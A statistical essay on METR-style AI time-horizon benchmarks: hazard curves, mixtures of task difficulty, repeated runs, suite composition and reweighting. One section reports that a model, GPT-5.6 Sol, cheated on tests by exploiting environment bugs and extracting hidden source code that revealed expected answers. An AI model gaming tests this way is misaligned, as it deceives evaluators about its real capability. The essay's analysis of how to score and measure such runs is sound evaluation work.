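Hamilton suggests that people are better than models at correcting their errors. But Ord had pointed out that the human curve pools people of different ability. Even if each person had a constant hazard, differences between people would make the pooled curve fall more slowly than an exponential. The same problem arises for a single model if its tasks differ in difficulty.

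### How mixed difficulty imitates a declining hazard

Suppose that the hazard is constant on every task, with a half-life of 30 minutes for half the tasks of each length and 300 minutes for the other half. The average success rate falls to 50% at 78 minutes, to 25% at about 300 minutes and to 12.5% at 600 minutes, so the successive halvings take 78, 222 and 300 minutes. Someone who saw only the averages would conclude that the hazard declines, although it is constant on every task. The harder tasks account for most of the failures at short lengths. By 300 minutes the model fails nearly all of them, and the average then falls only as fast as the success rate on the easier ones.

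A gamma distribution allows the hazard to take any positive value. Its density is r^a λ^(a−1) e^(−rλ)/Γ(a), where a and r are positive constants and the mean hazard is a/r. If the hazard has this distribution over the tasks of every length, the average success rate is

S(t) = ∫₀^∞ e^(−λt) · r^a λ^(a−1) e^(−rλ)/Γ(a) dλ = [r^a/Γ(a)] ∫₀^∞ λ^(a−1) e^(−(r+t)λ) dλ.

The last integral equals Γ(a)/(r + t)^a, so

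S(t) = [r/(r + t)]^a = (1 + t/r)^(−a).

For t much larger than r, this is a power law with exponent a. The apparent hazard at length t is a/(r + t), which declines as t grows.

The integral has the same form as the one for repeated attempts, with length replacing the number of attempts and λ replacing p. Here, though, the easiest tasks, those with the lowest hazards, determine the share that the model completes at long task lengths.

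### The tail of METR's curve

METR fits a logistic curve to the logarithm of task length. Written in terms of the length itself, the curve is

S(t) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β),

where h is the 50% horizon and β is the slope. Statisticians call this shape log-logistic. When t is much larger than h, it is close to (h/t)^β, another power law. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), so METR's 59 and 15 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet imply a slope of about 1.

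With a slope of exactly 1, METR's curve is identical to the gamma mixture with a = 1 and r = h. A horizon of 100 minutes and a slope of 1 would therefore result if each task had a constant hazard and the hazards were exponentially distributed across tasks with a mean of 1% per minute.

The table compares three curves that share a 50% horizon of 100 minutes.

| Task length | Constant hazard | Weibull, κ = 0.6 | Log-logistic, slope 1 |
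|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 93% | 84% | 91% |
| 25 minutes | 84% | 74% | 80% |
| 100 minutes | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 400 minutes | 6% | 20% | 20% |
| 1,600 minutes | 0.002% | 2.6% | 6% |

At 400 minutes, the success rate predicted by the constant-hazard model is less than a third of that predicted by the Weibull and log-logistic curves, which agree. Those two curves diverge for longer tasks, because a Weibull curve eventually falls faster than any power law. They also differ for very short tasks, and Ord gives an example in which the 99% horizon is 20 times shorter under the Weibull curve.

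METR's data do not clearly favour either curve. In Hamilton's comparison of 14 language models, the Weibull curve fitted seven better and the logistic curve fitted the other seven better, while a joint analysis slightly favoured the logistic. METR (2026) compared a range of curves by leaving out one family of similar tasks at a time and predicting the results on that family. A logistic curve with the same slope for every model did best, and the Weibull curve did about as well as METR's usual logistic curve, which has a separate slope for each model.

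Success rates on very long tasks are hard to estimate because METR's suite has no tasks longer than 30 hours. For the strongest models, the estimated slope of the logistic curve depends heavily on short tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 occasionally fails very easy tasks, which would be almost impossible under a steep curve, so the fitted curve is shallower. When METR replaced all of that model's results on tasks under 15 minutes with successes, its estimated 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over 2 hours. A prediction for tasks of several days would therefore depend partly on failures in tasks that take a few minutes.

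### Why the curve alone can't settle the question

In *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026), a single model covers both explanations. A task of length t has success probability

p = exp(−Z (t/s)^w),

where Z is a random difficulty factor that differs between tasks, and w describes how the hazard changes within each task. (Zhao writes k for w.) The hazard within a task declines if w is below 1, stays constant if w = 1, and rises if w is above 1.

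Zhao proves that a log-logistic curve with slope β can arise from any within-task slope w greater than or equal to β, but not from a smaller one, because averaging over tasks of unequal difficulty makes the curve shallower. The same holds for a Weibull curve, with κ in place of β. Hamilton's estimates of κ below 1 therefore imply only that w is at least κ, and the hazard could still rise within every task. In one of Zhao's simulations, every task had a constant hazard but difficulty varied, and the fitted Weibull curve had a κ of 0.53.

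A slope above 1 would be more informative because no mixture of constant hazards can produce it, so within this model the hazard would have to rise. The slope is above 1 exactly when the 80% horizon is more than a quarter of the 50% horizon, so readers can check this from the published horizons.

### What a second run reveals

If the model runs each task twice, and the runs are independent, the chance that both succeed is

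p² = exp(−2Z (t/s)^w) = exp(−Z (2^(1/w) t/s)^w).

The right-hand side is the chance of succeeding once on a task of the same difficulty that is 2^(1/w) times as long. If Z has the same distribution at every length, the relation also holds after averaging over Z, so Pass^2 at length t equals the ordinary success rate at length 2^(1/w) t. With a constant hazard the factor is 2, because attempting a task twice carries the same risk of failure as attempting one twice as long.

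Here are three cases with exactly the same success curve, a log-logistic with a slope of 0.8 and a 50% horizon of 100 minutes:

| Hazard within each task | w | Success at 400 minutes | Pass^2 at 100 minutes | Length at which Pass^2 is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declining | 0.8 | 25% | 33% | 42 minutes |
| Constant | 1 | 25% | 36% | 50 minutes |
| Rising | 2 | 25% | 43% | 71 minutes |

Two runs of the same task have the same outcome more often when tasks differ more in difficulty. When these differences are large, they explain much of the average success curve's shallow slope, and the curve for each individual task must be steeper than the average.

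Whether tasks of the same length differ in difficulty matters to anyone who reuses a model on a task it has already completed. Under constant hazards, with a slope of 1 and a 100-minute horizon, the model succeeds on 20% of 400-minute tasks. Once it has completed a particular 400-minute task, its chance of completing that task again is 56%. If all 400-minute tasks were equally hard, that chance would still be 20%, because one success would not change the odds of another.

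METR typically runs each task eight times, so we can check how often a model's runs of the same task agree. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, calculated that all the runs of a task should agree about 60% of the time if a model's success probability depended only on the task's length. In METR's data, they agreed 83% of the time. Unless something other than difficulty makes the runs agree, tasks of the same length differ greatly in difficulty for the same model. A declining hazard on tasks that are otherwise alike cannot explain this agreement.

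### Estimates from METR's repeated runs

Zhao estimated 1/w, the distance between the ordinary curve and the Pass^2 curve in doublings of task length, from METR's two public releases of individual results. This distance is 1 for a constant hazard, above 1 for a declining hazard and below 1 for a rising one. The older release has 170 tasks and 41,629 runs, and the newer one has 228 tasks and 24,008 runs. The releases share 155 tasks, so the newer one is not an independent replication.

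In the main analyses, no model had a 95% interval for 1/w entirely above 1, so there is no clear sign that the hazard declines within tasks. As Zhao says, though, failing to detect a decline doesn't show that there is none.

For the strongest models, many of the intervals for 1/w lie entirely below 1, which points to a rising hazard. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, has an estimated 1/w of 0.53, with an interval from 0.29 to 0.93. Its 50% horizon in Zhao's fit is 664 minutes. The estimate implies that two runs would both succeed half the time on tasks of about 460 minutes, compared with 332 minutes under a constant hazard.

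The table counts the models with a 50% horizon of at least 100 minutes whose interval lies entirely below 1.

| Runs and tasks included | Older release | Newer release |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs of runs | 5 of 5 | 9 of 10 |
| Only pairs of runs from different batches | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Only tasks with measured human times | 3 of 5 | 0 of 10 |
| Only tasks with estimated human times | Not available | 0 of 6 |

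The answer is much less certain in the newer release once Zhao separates the tasks by whether METR measured or estimated their human times. Over all eligible models, the median 1/w was 0.66 with both kinds of task, 0.78 with measured times only and 0.98 with estimated times only, though the three medians don't cover exactly the same models. Using only measured times also removes most of the long tasks, because METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

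A different calculation from the same data supports the same conclusion. Zhao reports that Merlet Echavarría compared the 50% horizon for succeeding in one run with the 50% horizon for succeeding in all four of four runs, and found the second to be 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter on average. If hazards were constant, it would be four times shorter.

### What the estimates assume

The estimate assumes that runs of the same task are independent. If a shared technical fault makes a whole batch fail, the runs agree for a reason unrelated to difficulty, and the estimate shifts towards a rising hazard. Zhao therefore repeated the analysis with pairs of runs that started at different times. A direct test found no excess agreement within batches, but it would usually miss a correlation of 0.1. Using pairs from different batches does not correct for problems that affect every batch.

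The difficulty factor Z must also have the same distribution at every task length, which may not be true of METR's tasks. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how hard each task is for AI models and found that average difficulty hardly rises as human completion time goes from 2 to 30 minutes. If the hazard per human minute were constant and Z had the same distribution throughout, a 30-minute task would have 15 times the cumulative hazard of a 2-minute one. Over that range, human minutes seem to be a poor measure of a model's opportunity to fail.

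The estimator also assumes that the average success curve is log-logistic. When Zhao let the curve take any declining shape, the intervals became so wide that all of them included 1. The direction of the result depends less on the Weibull form within tasks, because Zhao proves that the Pass^2 curve is at least one doubling away from the ordinary curve for any hazard whose average up to each point of a task never rises. Estimating w from three successes instead of two checks the statistical model as a whole. The two estimates differed significantly for 5 of 20 AI models in the newer release, when about one would be expected by chance.

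None of these data include the same task at several lengths. Interpreting w as a change in hazard during a task therefore assumes that a 100-minute task behaves like the first 100 minutes of a longer one. Without that assumption, a w above 1 means only that difficulty for the model grows more than proportionally with the time a task takes humans. Errors in a long task might compound, or longer tasks might demand abilities that the model lacks. Zhao suggests cutting the same task off at several points and running each version repeatedly, which would distinguish these cases.

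The intervals have no correction for the large number of comparisons. Zhao also states that AI assistants did much of the mathematical derivation and wrote the code. The formula for two runs takes one line to check, but the data analysis would benefit from independent replication.

For now, the evidence that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty is much stronger than the evidence about how the hazard changes within a task. Ord's concession reasonably described METR's average curves, which fall more slowly than an exponential, but it doesn't follow that an agent becomes less likely to fail as it works through a given task.

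### An 80% horizon for which task?

When tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, "the length at which the model succeeds 80% of the time" can refer either to a task of typical difficulty for its length or to a task drawn at random from tasks of that length.

Suppose that half of all tasks are typical, and that the success rate on them follows a log-logistic curve with a slope of 2 and a 50% horizon of 100 minutes. A quarter are as hard as typical tasks five times as long, and the remaining quarter are as easy as typical tasks a fifth as long.

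| Task length | Typical task | Hard task | Easy task | Average over all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 minutes | 93% | 34% | 99.7% | 80% |
| 50 minutes | 80% | 14% | 99% | 68% |
| 100 minutes | 50% | 4% | 96% | 50% |

The 80% horizon is 50 minutes for a typical task but only 28 minutes for a task drawn at random. At 50 minutes, the hard tasks lower the average far more than the easy ones raise it, because the success rate on an easy task can't exceed 100%. At 100 minutes the two effects cancel, so the 50% horizon is the same under both definitions. If the factor were 20 instead of 5, the 80% horizon for a random task would fall below 10 minutes. Zhao mentions a reanalysis of METR's data in which the choice between the two definitions changed the 80% horizon by about a factor of ten.

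METR's curve depends only on task length and is fitted to the results on all tasks, so it approximates the average success rate at each length, as far as a logistic shape allows. That average is the right figure for someone who will give the model a mix of jobs and knows only how long each would take a person. It is too low for someone who has reason to think a job is of ordinary difficulty for its length, and far too high for a job that is hard for its length.

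The mixture also changes the apparent slope. In the example, every kind of task has a slope of 2, but the average curve has a 50% horizon of 100 minutes and an 80% horizon of 28 minutes, which correspond to a slope of about 1.1. Using that shallower slope to predict the model's performance on one kind of task would underestimate its success on the short versions and overestimate it on the long ones.

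Errors in the recorded human times make tasks look more varied than they are. According to METR's analysis, 80% of the times estimated without a successful human attempt are within a factor of four of the true length, so some tasks that appear hard are longer than recorded. METR's rough correction raises the 80% horizon by about 20%, but METR can't rule out anything from no change to a 50% increase.

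## How benchmark composition changes the extrapolation

METR's 80% horizon depends partly on how many unusually hard tasks its suite has at each length. Any average over tasks depends on the mix of tasks, and extrapolation usually strengthens this dependence, because a kind of task that barely affects today's average can determine the forecast.

### The group with the smallest exponent

Suppose a benchmark consists of several groups of tasks whose weights w₁, w₂ and so on add up to 1. Its unsolved share after k attempts is the weighted sum

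U(k) = w₁U₁(k) + w₂U₂(k) + …,

where U₁(k) is the unsolved share within group 1, and so on. If each group follows a power law C k^(−b) with its own C and b, the ratio of group 1's contribution to group 2's is

(w₁C₁ / w₂C₂) · k^(−(b₁ − b₂)).

When b₁ is larger than b₂, this ratio shrinks towards zero as k grows, whatever the weights. At large k, the group with the smallest exponent therefore supplies almost all the unsolved tasks. The two contributions are equal where the ratio is 1, which gives the crossover point

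k* = (w₁C₁ / w₂C₂)^(1/(b₁ − b₂)).

For example, suppose that after k attempts the unsolved share is k^(−1.5) for 95% of tasks and k^(−0.3) for the other 5%. The smaller group makes up most of the unsolved tasks after 19^(1/1.2), or about 12, attempts.

| Attempts k | Contribution of the 95% | Contribution of the 5% | Unsolved, whole benchmark | Unsolved without the 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.0% | 2.5% | 5.5% | 3.2% |
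| 100 | 0.10% | 1.26% | 1.35% | 0.10% |
| 1,000 | 0.003% | 0.63% | 0.63% | 0.003% |
| 10,000 | 0.0001% | 0.32% | 0.32% | 0.0001% |

Removing one task in twenty lowers the failure rate by a factor of less than two at 10 attempts per task and by a factor of 200 at 1,000. It also reduces the number of attempts per task the model needs to solve 99% of the benchmark from about 234 to 22.

Giving the hard group a smaller weight only delays the crossover. If the hard group made up 0.5% of the tasks, it would dominate after about 82 attempts, and at 0.05% after about 560. The gap between the exponents matters more. If the easier group had an exponent of 0.5 instead of 1.5, the crossover would move from 12 attempts to about 2.5 million, too many for an evaluator to observe it.

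The slope of the aggregate curve on a log-log plot is an average of the groups' exponents, weighted by each group's share of the tasks still unsolved. In the example, this average falls from 0.95 at 10 attempts to 0.31 at 1,000. An evaluator who extended the curve in a straight line from 10 attempts would predict that 0.07% of the tasks remain unsolved at 1,000, about a ninth of the true share.

Random variation in which tasks are chosen has a similar effect. A benchmark of 100 tasks drawn from this population would contain between two and nine hard tasks 93% of the time. Across that range, its expected unsolved share after 1,000 attempts would rise from about 0.25% to 1.1%, in proportion to the number of hard tasks. More attempts per task would not narrow the range.

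The most reliable tasks dominate Pass^k at large k, so a few trivial tasks have the same effect on it. If 5% of a benchmark's tasks have p = 1, Pass^k can never fall below 5%.

### The average request and the most vulnerable one

In a safety test, success means that an attack works, so the hard tail of the difficulty distribution contains the requests that the model resists best. These requests determine how slowly the average ASR@k approaches 100%, but a developer may care much more about the request that the model resists least.

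Suppose a test has 100 harmful requests. One succeeds with probability p = 0.1 on each attempt, and the other 99 with p = 0.0001. After 100 attempts at each, the average ASR is 2.0%, but the vulnerable request has almost certainly succeeded at least once. Its chance of having succeeded passes 50% at the seventh attempt, while the average ASR takes about 6,800 attempts per request to pass 50%.

Adding another 100 requests with p = 0.0001 would lower the average ASR@100 to 1.5% without making the model any safer. The figure for the most vulnerable request would stay the same. That figure also depends on composition, though, because a larger set is more likely to include a very vulnerable request.

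Which figure to report depends on whether the requests are substitutes. If several requests lead to the same dangerous information, an attacker needs only the easiest one, so the highest p in that group is the relevant figure. If the harms are unrelated, a single maximum over the whole test doesn't show which harm is the problem. A developer could report the average and maximum for each kind of harm, along with the number of requests in each category.

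### METR changes its suite

METR's time horizons show how changing the tasks affects a trend. In January 2026, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, which raised the number of tasks of eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. It then re-estimated the horizons of 14 models.

The doubling time of the 50% horizon, measured since 2024, fell from 109 days to 89. The first figure implies that horizons grow about tenfold a year, and the second about seventeenfold, so forecasts two years ahead differ by a factor of almost three. Measured since 2023, the doubling time fell from 165 days to 131. Over the whole period from 2019 it stayed at 196 days, but METR had no new estimates for the three earliest models and reused the old ones.

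The recent trend became steeper because estimates fell for early models and rose for later ones. Two versions of GPT-4 dropped by 57% and 35%, while GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 gained 55% and 11%. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, which it calls a natural consequence of updating the suite without rigid selection criteria. It considers the improvement in the suite worth the change in what the horizon measures.

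METR also switched the software it uses to run the tests, and attributes a relatively small part of the changes to this switch. Its published comparisons for four models make it possible to roughly separate the two effects. The table gives 50% horizons in minutes.

| Model | Old tasks, old software | Old tasks, new software | New tasks, new software |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 57 |
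| o3 | 94 | 78 | 119 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 270 | 320 |

From GPT-4o to Claude Opus 4.5, the horizon doubled 5.0 times on the old tasks and software, 5.5 times on the old tasks with the new software, and 6.0 times after both changes. For this pair, the new software added about as many doublings as the new tasks. Results from two models with wide error margins aren't enough to overturn METR's overall judgement, but they are a reason not to attribute the whole drop from 109 to 89 days to benchmark composition.

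METR notes that its new estimate of the doubling time since 2023 lies within the old confidence interval. As METR also explains, this offers limited reassurance, because the interval describes how much the estimate would vary with an entirely new set of tasks, and the two suites share most of their tasks.

### A few tasks at the long end

In its March 2026 note on modelling assumptions, METR names the choice of tasks as the most important source of uncertainty in its horizon estimates, ahead of the choice of curve. About 230 tasks have to cover lengths from one second to more than 20 hours. They also differ in subject and messiness, so the kinds of task that happen to be common at a given length have a lot of influence on the estimates. The resulting confidence intervals often extend a factor of two in each direction.

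A few tasks can greatly change a model's estimated horizon. When METR left out the 15% of tasks whose descriptions and solutions are public, most models' 50% horizons changed by 5–10%, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, from 12 hours to just over 7. Almost the whole difference came from five machine-learning research tasks that METR's suite takes from RE-Bench. On four of them, success rates rose from 0%, 25%, 25% and 50% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 100%, 100%, 86% and 100% for Opus 4.6. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks. METR suspects that the model is simply good at optimisation problems like these. If so, each horizon is accurate for the mix of tasks it was measured on.

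Critics have long complained that the suite has too few tasks of some lengths. The original suite had only 14 tasks of one to four hours, although most of the leading models of 2025 had their 50% horizons in that range. More runs per task would have helped little, because many tasks give the same result every time. METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeds on about a third, always fails on about a third, and has mixed results on the rest. If the mixed tasks have success probabilities near 0.5, the average success rate over 14 tasks with this mix has a standard error of about 11 percentage points even with unlimited runs. On a success curve with a slope of 1, an error of 11 points near the middle shifts the 50% horizon by a factor of about 1.5. METR's fit also uses shorter and longer tasks, which reduces the error but makes the result depend more on the assumed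 curve.

The added long tasks helped lower the upper end of Claude Opus 4.5's confidence interval from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. The recorded lengths of the longest tasks are probably too high on average, since extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated. But when METR capped every task at eight hours, recent models' horizons fell by only 10–15%, so the long horizons are not due to a few badly overestimated tasks.

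The suite still has only five tasks, out of 228, that are designed to take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*, and METR marks horizons above 16 hours as unreliable. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) had already described the expanded suite as nearly saturated.

### One model, three horizons

With so few long tasks, how a handful of runs are scored can greatly change the result. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one case, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

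| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, even though both come from the same runs. At one doubling every 89 days, that gap equals more than a year of progress. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

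Each treatment assumes something about what would have happened without cheating. Counting these runs as failures assumes that the model couldn't have solved the task honestly, which is probably too harsh in some cases. Counting them as successes gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Discarding them assumes that the model cheats equally often on tasks it could and couldn't solve. If it cheats mainly when it is stuck, most of the discarded runs would have been failures, and the remaining runs make it look too capable. Discarding runs also changes the composition of the suite. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks.

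### Whether each doubling means the same thing

A forecast based on a doubling time assumes that going from tasks that take people 3 minutes to tasks that take 30 requires about as much progress as going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Nguyen and Fithian tested this in October 2026, using METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models. Their statistical models include a smooth function f that converts the logarithm of the time a task takes people into its difficulty for AI. METR's usual analysis in effect makes f a straight line.

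The fitted function f, which maps log₂ human time to difficulty, is close to linear except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it is nearly flat. Going from 3 to 30 minutes therefore adds much less difficulty than other tenfold increases in human time. If ability is measured on the same scale as difficulty, a model has a 50% horizon of h when its ability equals f(log₂ h). If ability rises by r units a year, the horizon doubles r/f′ times a year, where f′ is the rise in difficulty for each doubling of human time. Where f is half as steep, the horizon doubles twice as often at the same rate of ability growth.

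Nguyen and Fithian compared the statistical models by fitting them to some families of tasks and predicting the results on others. On all 12 accuracy measures, their two models did better than a version of METR's curve with a common slope. Much of the gain came from AI models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of the new estimates for these fell outside METR's 95% intervals. For the strongest AI models, the fitted success curves are almost the same whichever statistical model is used.

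The correction therefore affects the start of the recent trend more than its end. Both GPT-4 versions whose horizons fell sharply in January 2026 were in the flat stretch, with estimates between 3.5 and 8.5 minutes. Human time is a weak predictor of difficulty there, so a modest change in the tasks may have been enough to change the estimates substantially.

Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth in METR's data. After rescaling, their estimates of the models' general ability on the suite match METR's horizons with an R² of 0.996. METR's chart may therefore be a good measure of ability on these tasks even where it is a poor guide to task length. But a forecast for tasks of a week or a month requires f beyond 30 hours, where the suite has no tasks. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that the straight line continues for longer tasks. If f is flat there, a small gain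 in ability could raise horizons sharply, and if it is steep, horizons could appear to stall.

Errors in the human times affect estimated horizons much more than doubling times. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in those times through METR's calculation. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and accounting for failed human attempts raises them by 28–47%. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variant.

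Most of this robustness follows from simple algebra. If every recorded time is too long by the same factor, so is every horizon, and the ratio between two horizons does not change. The trend is distorted only when the error varies with task length. If the recorded time is proportional to t^γ, where t is the true time, then a true horizon h becomes proportional to h^γ and the doubling time is divided by γ. With γ = 0.9, a true doubling time of 89 days would appear as 99. One possible error of this kind, identified by ErnestScribbler, is that METR gave harder tasks to stronger people, whose faster times would make those tasks look shorter than they are. The public data can't rule this out.

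### Tasks chosen for being hard, or for being solvable

As models saturate a benchmark, its developers look for tasks that current models fail. If they keep only tasks on which a model failed n times in a row, the density of p, the model's success probability on a task, changes from f(p) to a multiple of f(p)(1 − p)^n. A Beta(α, β) distribution becomes Beta(α, β + n).

Removing the tasks a model solves within ten attempts lowers its success rates but leaves the tail exponent α the same, because this filter hardly affects tasks with p near zero. On the Beta(0.4, 4) benchmark, the filter reduces the model's pass@1 from 9.1% to 2.8% and its pass@100 from 74% to 57%.

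When n is small, the selection also makes a model appear to improve when it hasn't. If p is uniform between 0 and 1 and the developer keeps the tasks that a model failed in a single attempt, the model scores 0% on the recorded attempts and 33% when it tries again, because the selected tasks include many that it failed by chance.

Selecting tasks this way also distorts comparisons between models. Suppose a second model is equally good on average, and its p is also uniformly distributed but unrelated to the first model's. It would score 50% on the selected tasks, while the model used to select them would score 33%. If both models had the same p on every task, both would score 33%. The second model's apparent lead therefore depends on how similar its weaknesses are to the first model's.

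Developers sometimes apply the opposite filter for quality control, keeping only tasks that a model has solved at least once in n attempts. This removes many broken tasks, but it distorts an extrapolation far more. The filter multiplies the density by 1 − (1 − p)^n, which is close to np for small p. A density proportional to p^(b−1) becomes proportional to p^b, so the tail exponent rises from b to b + 1. If the developer of the Beta(0.4, 4) benchmark keeps only tasks solved within 100 attempts, the unsolved share after 1,000 new attempts drops from 10.6% to 0.5%. An evaluator who didn't know about the filter would conclude that the model has almost no hard tail.

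Newly added tasks often differ from the old ones in several ways at once. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models did worse on tasks that call for judgement. In one, they had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the results useful. Such tasks make a suite more realistic, but if most of the longest tasks are also the most open-ended, a lower success rate on them could be due to either property. To separate the effects of length and open-endedness, an evaluator would need short open-ended tasks and long clear-cut ones.

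### Related tasks are not independent

METR's roughly 230 tasks belong to about 80 families of between 1 and 20 similar tasks. A model that has the skill a family requires may solve most of its members, so twenty related tasks carry less information than twenty unrelated ones. If every family has m tasks and the correlation between results within a family is ρ, the number of tasks n is worth

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

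independent ones. With 230 tasks, an average family of 2.9 and ρ = 0.5, that is about 119, and the true standard error is 1.4 times the naive one. Families of unequal size make the loss greater.

METR allows for this by giving each task a weight of one over the square root of its family's size, so a family of 16 counts as much as four unrelated tasks. It also calculates confidence intervals by repeatedly drawing families at random with replacement, then tasks within them, then runs of each task, and refitting the curve each time. The intervals therefore reflect the possibility that a different set of families would have given a different horizon.

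The weights also determine what the average measures. Equal weights per task give the expected success rate on a task drawn at random from the suite, while equal weights per family give the rate on a task from a randomly drawn family. METR's square-root weighting is a compromise between the two. Dropping the family weights changed METR's horizons by less than 10%, but the weights could matter much more in a forecast for many attempts. If the five hard tasks in a 100-task benchmark all belong to one family, the extrapolation depends entirely on that family.

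Most benchmarks don't label which tasks belong to the same family. In *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2026) used software to look for groups of prompts with similar meanings in 15 benchmarks or parts of benchmarks, and found signs of clustering in all 15. They then analysed four sets of adversarial prompts in detail, with 25 runs on each of two small models. Treating every prompt as independent overstated the number of independent samples by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6.

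On one of the four sets, the correction removed most of the difference between the models. Their plain average attack success rates were 31% and 21%. When each group of similar prompts counted equally, the rates were 26% and 24% with automatically detected groups, and 20% and 23% with groups labelled by hand, which reverses the order. A few large groups had evidently produced most of the original gap.

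For the first model, the correction narrowed the interval from 22–40% to 24–28%, even though it implies that the data contain less independent information. The narrower interval describes the average over the groups already in the benchmark, not over new groups of prompts. The method also assumes that every prompt in a group has the same p. If p varies within groups, the data contain more independent information than the number of groups suggests, so the factor of 5.6 may be too high.

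### Reweighting towards real use

If an evaluator knows how common each kind of task is in real use, correcting an average is easy. With success rate A_g in group g and a share v_g of real tasks in that group, the expected success rate is

v₁A₁ + v₂A₂ + ….

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's coding agents succeed on their own at 79% of tasks that involve monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involve launching them, and 25% of those that involve writing code to serve models. If the three kinds are equally common, the average is 46%. If monitoring makes up 70% of the work and the others 15% each, the average rises to 64%. With 10% monitoring, 30% launching and 60% writing code, it falls to 33%.

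Forecasts for many attempts on a new mix of tasks need a whole curve for each group, because the exponent of the old aggregate curve doesn't apply to the new mix. In the example with exponents of 1.5 and 0.3, if the hard group makes up half of real tasks instead of 5%, the unsolved share after 1,000 attempts rises from 0.63% to 6.3%, which can't be calculated from the aggregate curve alone.

Reweighting also reduces precision. If a benchmark has 95 tasks of one kind and 5 of another, and real use is evenly split between the two, each of the 5 tasks gets 19 times the weight of each of the 95. The usual formula for the effective sample size, one over the sum of the squared weights, gives 19, so the 100 tasks are about as informative as 19 equally weighted ones. Reweighting also cannot correct for kinds of task that the benchmark leaves out.

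METR's harshest critics complain mainly that its benchmark leaves out some kinds of task. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that the horizons can't be used to draw conclusions about the automation of real work, because the tasks are too contrived and the people who timed them were too small and biased a sample. He draws partly on METR's own list of differences between its tasks and real ones: software scores every task, no other agents are involved, resources are rarely limited, and mistakes rarely have lasting consequences. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that automatic scoring selects for clear-cut tasks, and that benchmarks therefore greatly overstate how long a task AI can handle in real research.

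The OpenAI data support Naam's claim about the level of the time horizon. In October 2026, the company's agents completed an estimated 46% of research tasks of two to four hours and 35% of those of four to eight hours, which suggests a 50% horizon of roughly two hours. METR's lowest figure for GPT-5.6 Sol, which it tested in June, was 11.3 hours. The comparison is rough because the tasks, time estimates and standards of success all differ.

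The same data are more favourable to METR on the trend. Between March and October, success rose from 23% to 46% on the two-to-four-hour tasks and from 13% to 35% on the longer ones. But Naam argues that OpenAI's horizon at 80% success is growing far more slowly than METR's chart predicts. Composition could also affect this comparison. If researchers give agents harder work as the agents improve, success rates within a given range of task lengths would understate the progress.

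METR concedes much of the criticism about the absolute lengths of its time horizons. It describes its tasks as much cleaner than real work, reports that agents do worse on messier tasks and when people judge their work as a whole, and expects horizons for all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. It defends the trend on the grounds that it found similar exponential growth in other domains, though with different absolute horizons. This is a reasonable response to the criticism that the growth is an accident of one suite, but it doesn't support reading a particular horizon as the length of job that a model can take over.

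### What to publish

Readers can redo most of these calculations if the evaluator publishes results for each task, but a single aggregate rate, or even a complete pass@k curve, is not enough.

| Item | What others can do with it |
|---|---|
| Successes and attempts for each model on each task | Recompute pass@k and Pass^k, fit a mixture, find the tasks that dominate a forecast |
| Rule for stopping attempts | Choose the right likelihood for the counts |
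| Task group, family and source | Calculate a curve for each group and errors that allow for related tasks |
| Weight of each task in the average | Reproduce the headline figure and replace the weights with their own |
| Runs flagged as cheating, as a separate count | Compare the results of treating them as failures, successes or missing |
| Human time, with failed attempts and whether someone timed or estimated it | Test how errors in task length affect a horizon |
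| Reasons for adding or removing tasks, and the models used to screen them | Judge how selection changed the difficulty distribution |

METR publishes its analysis code and the results of individual runs, which let Nguyen and Fithian refit its curves. Answering ErnestScribbler's remaining question, whether more skilled people attempted the harder tasks, requires data about those people that METR has not released.

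Developers have a good reason to keep the tasks private, since models could otherwise train on them. But they can publish the counts without the tasks. The counts for 228 tasks and 26 models fit in a file of about 6,000 rows, with a code number in place of each task's text.
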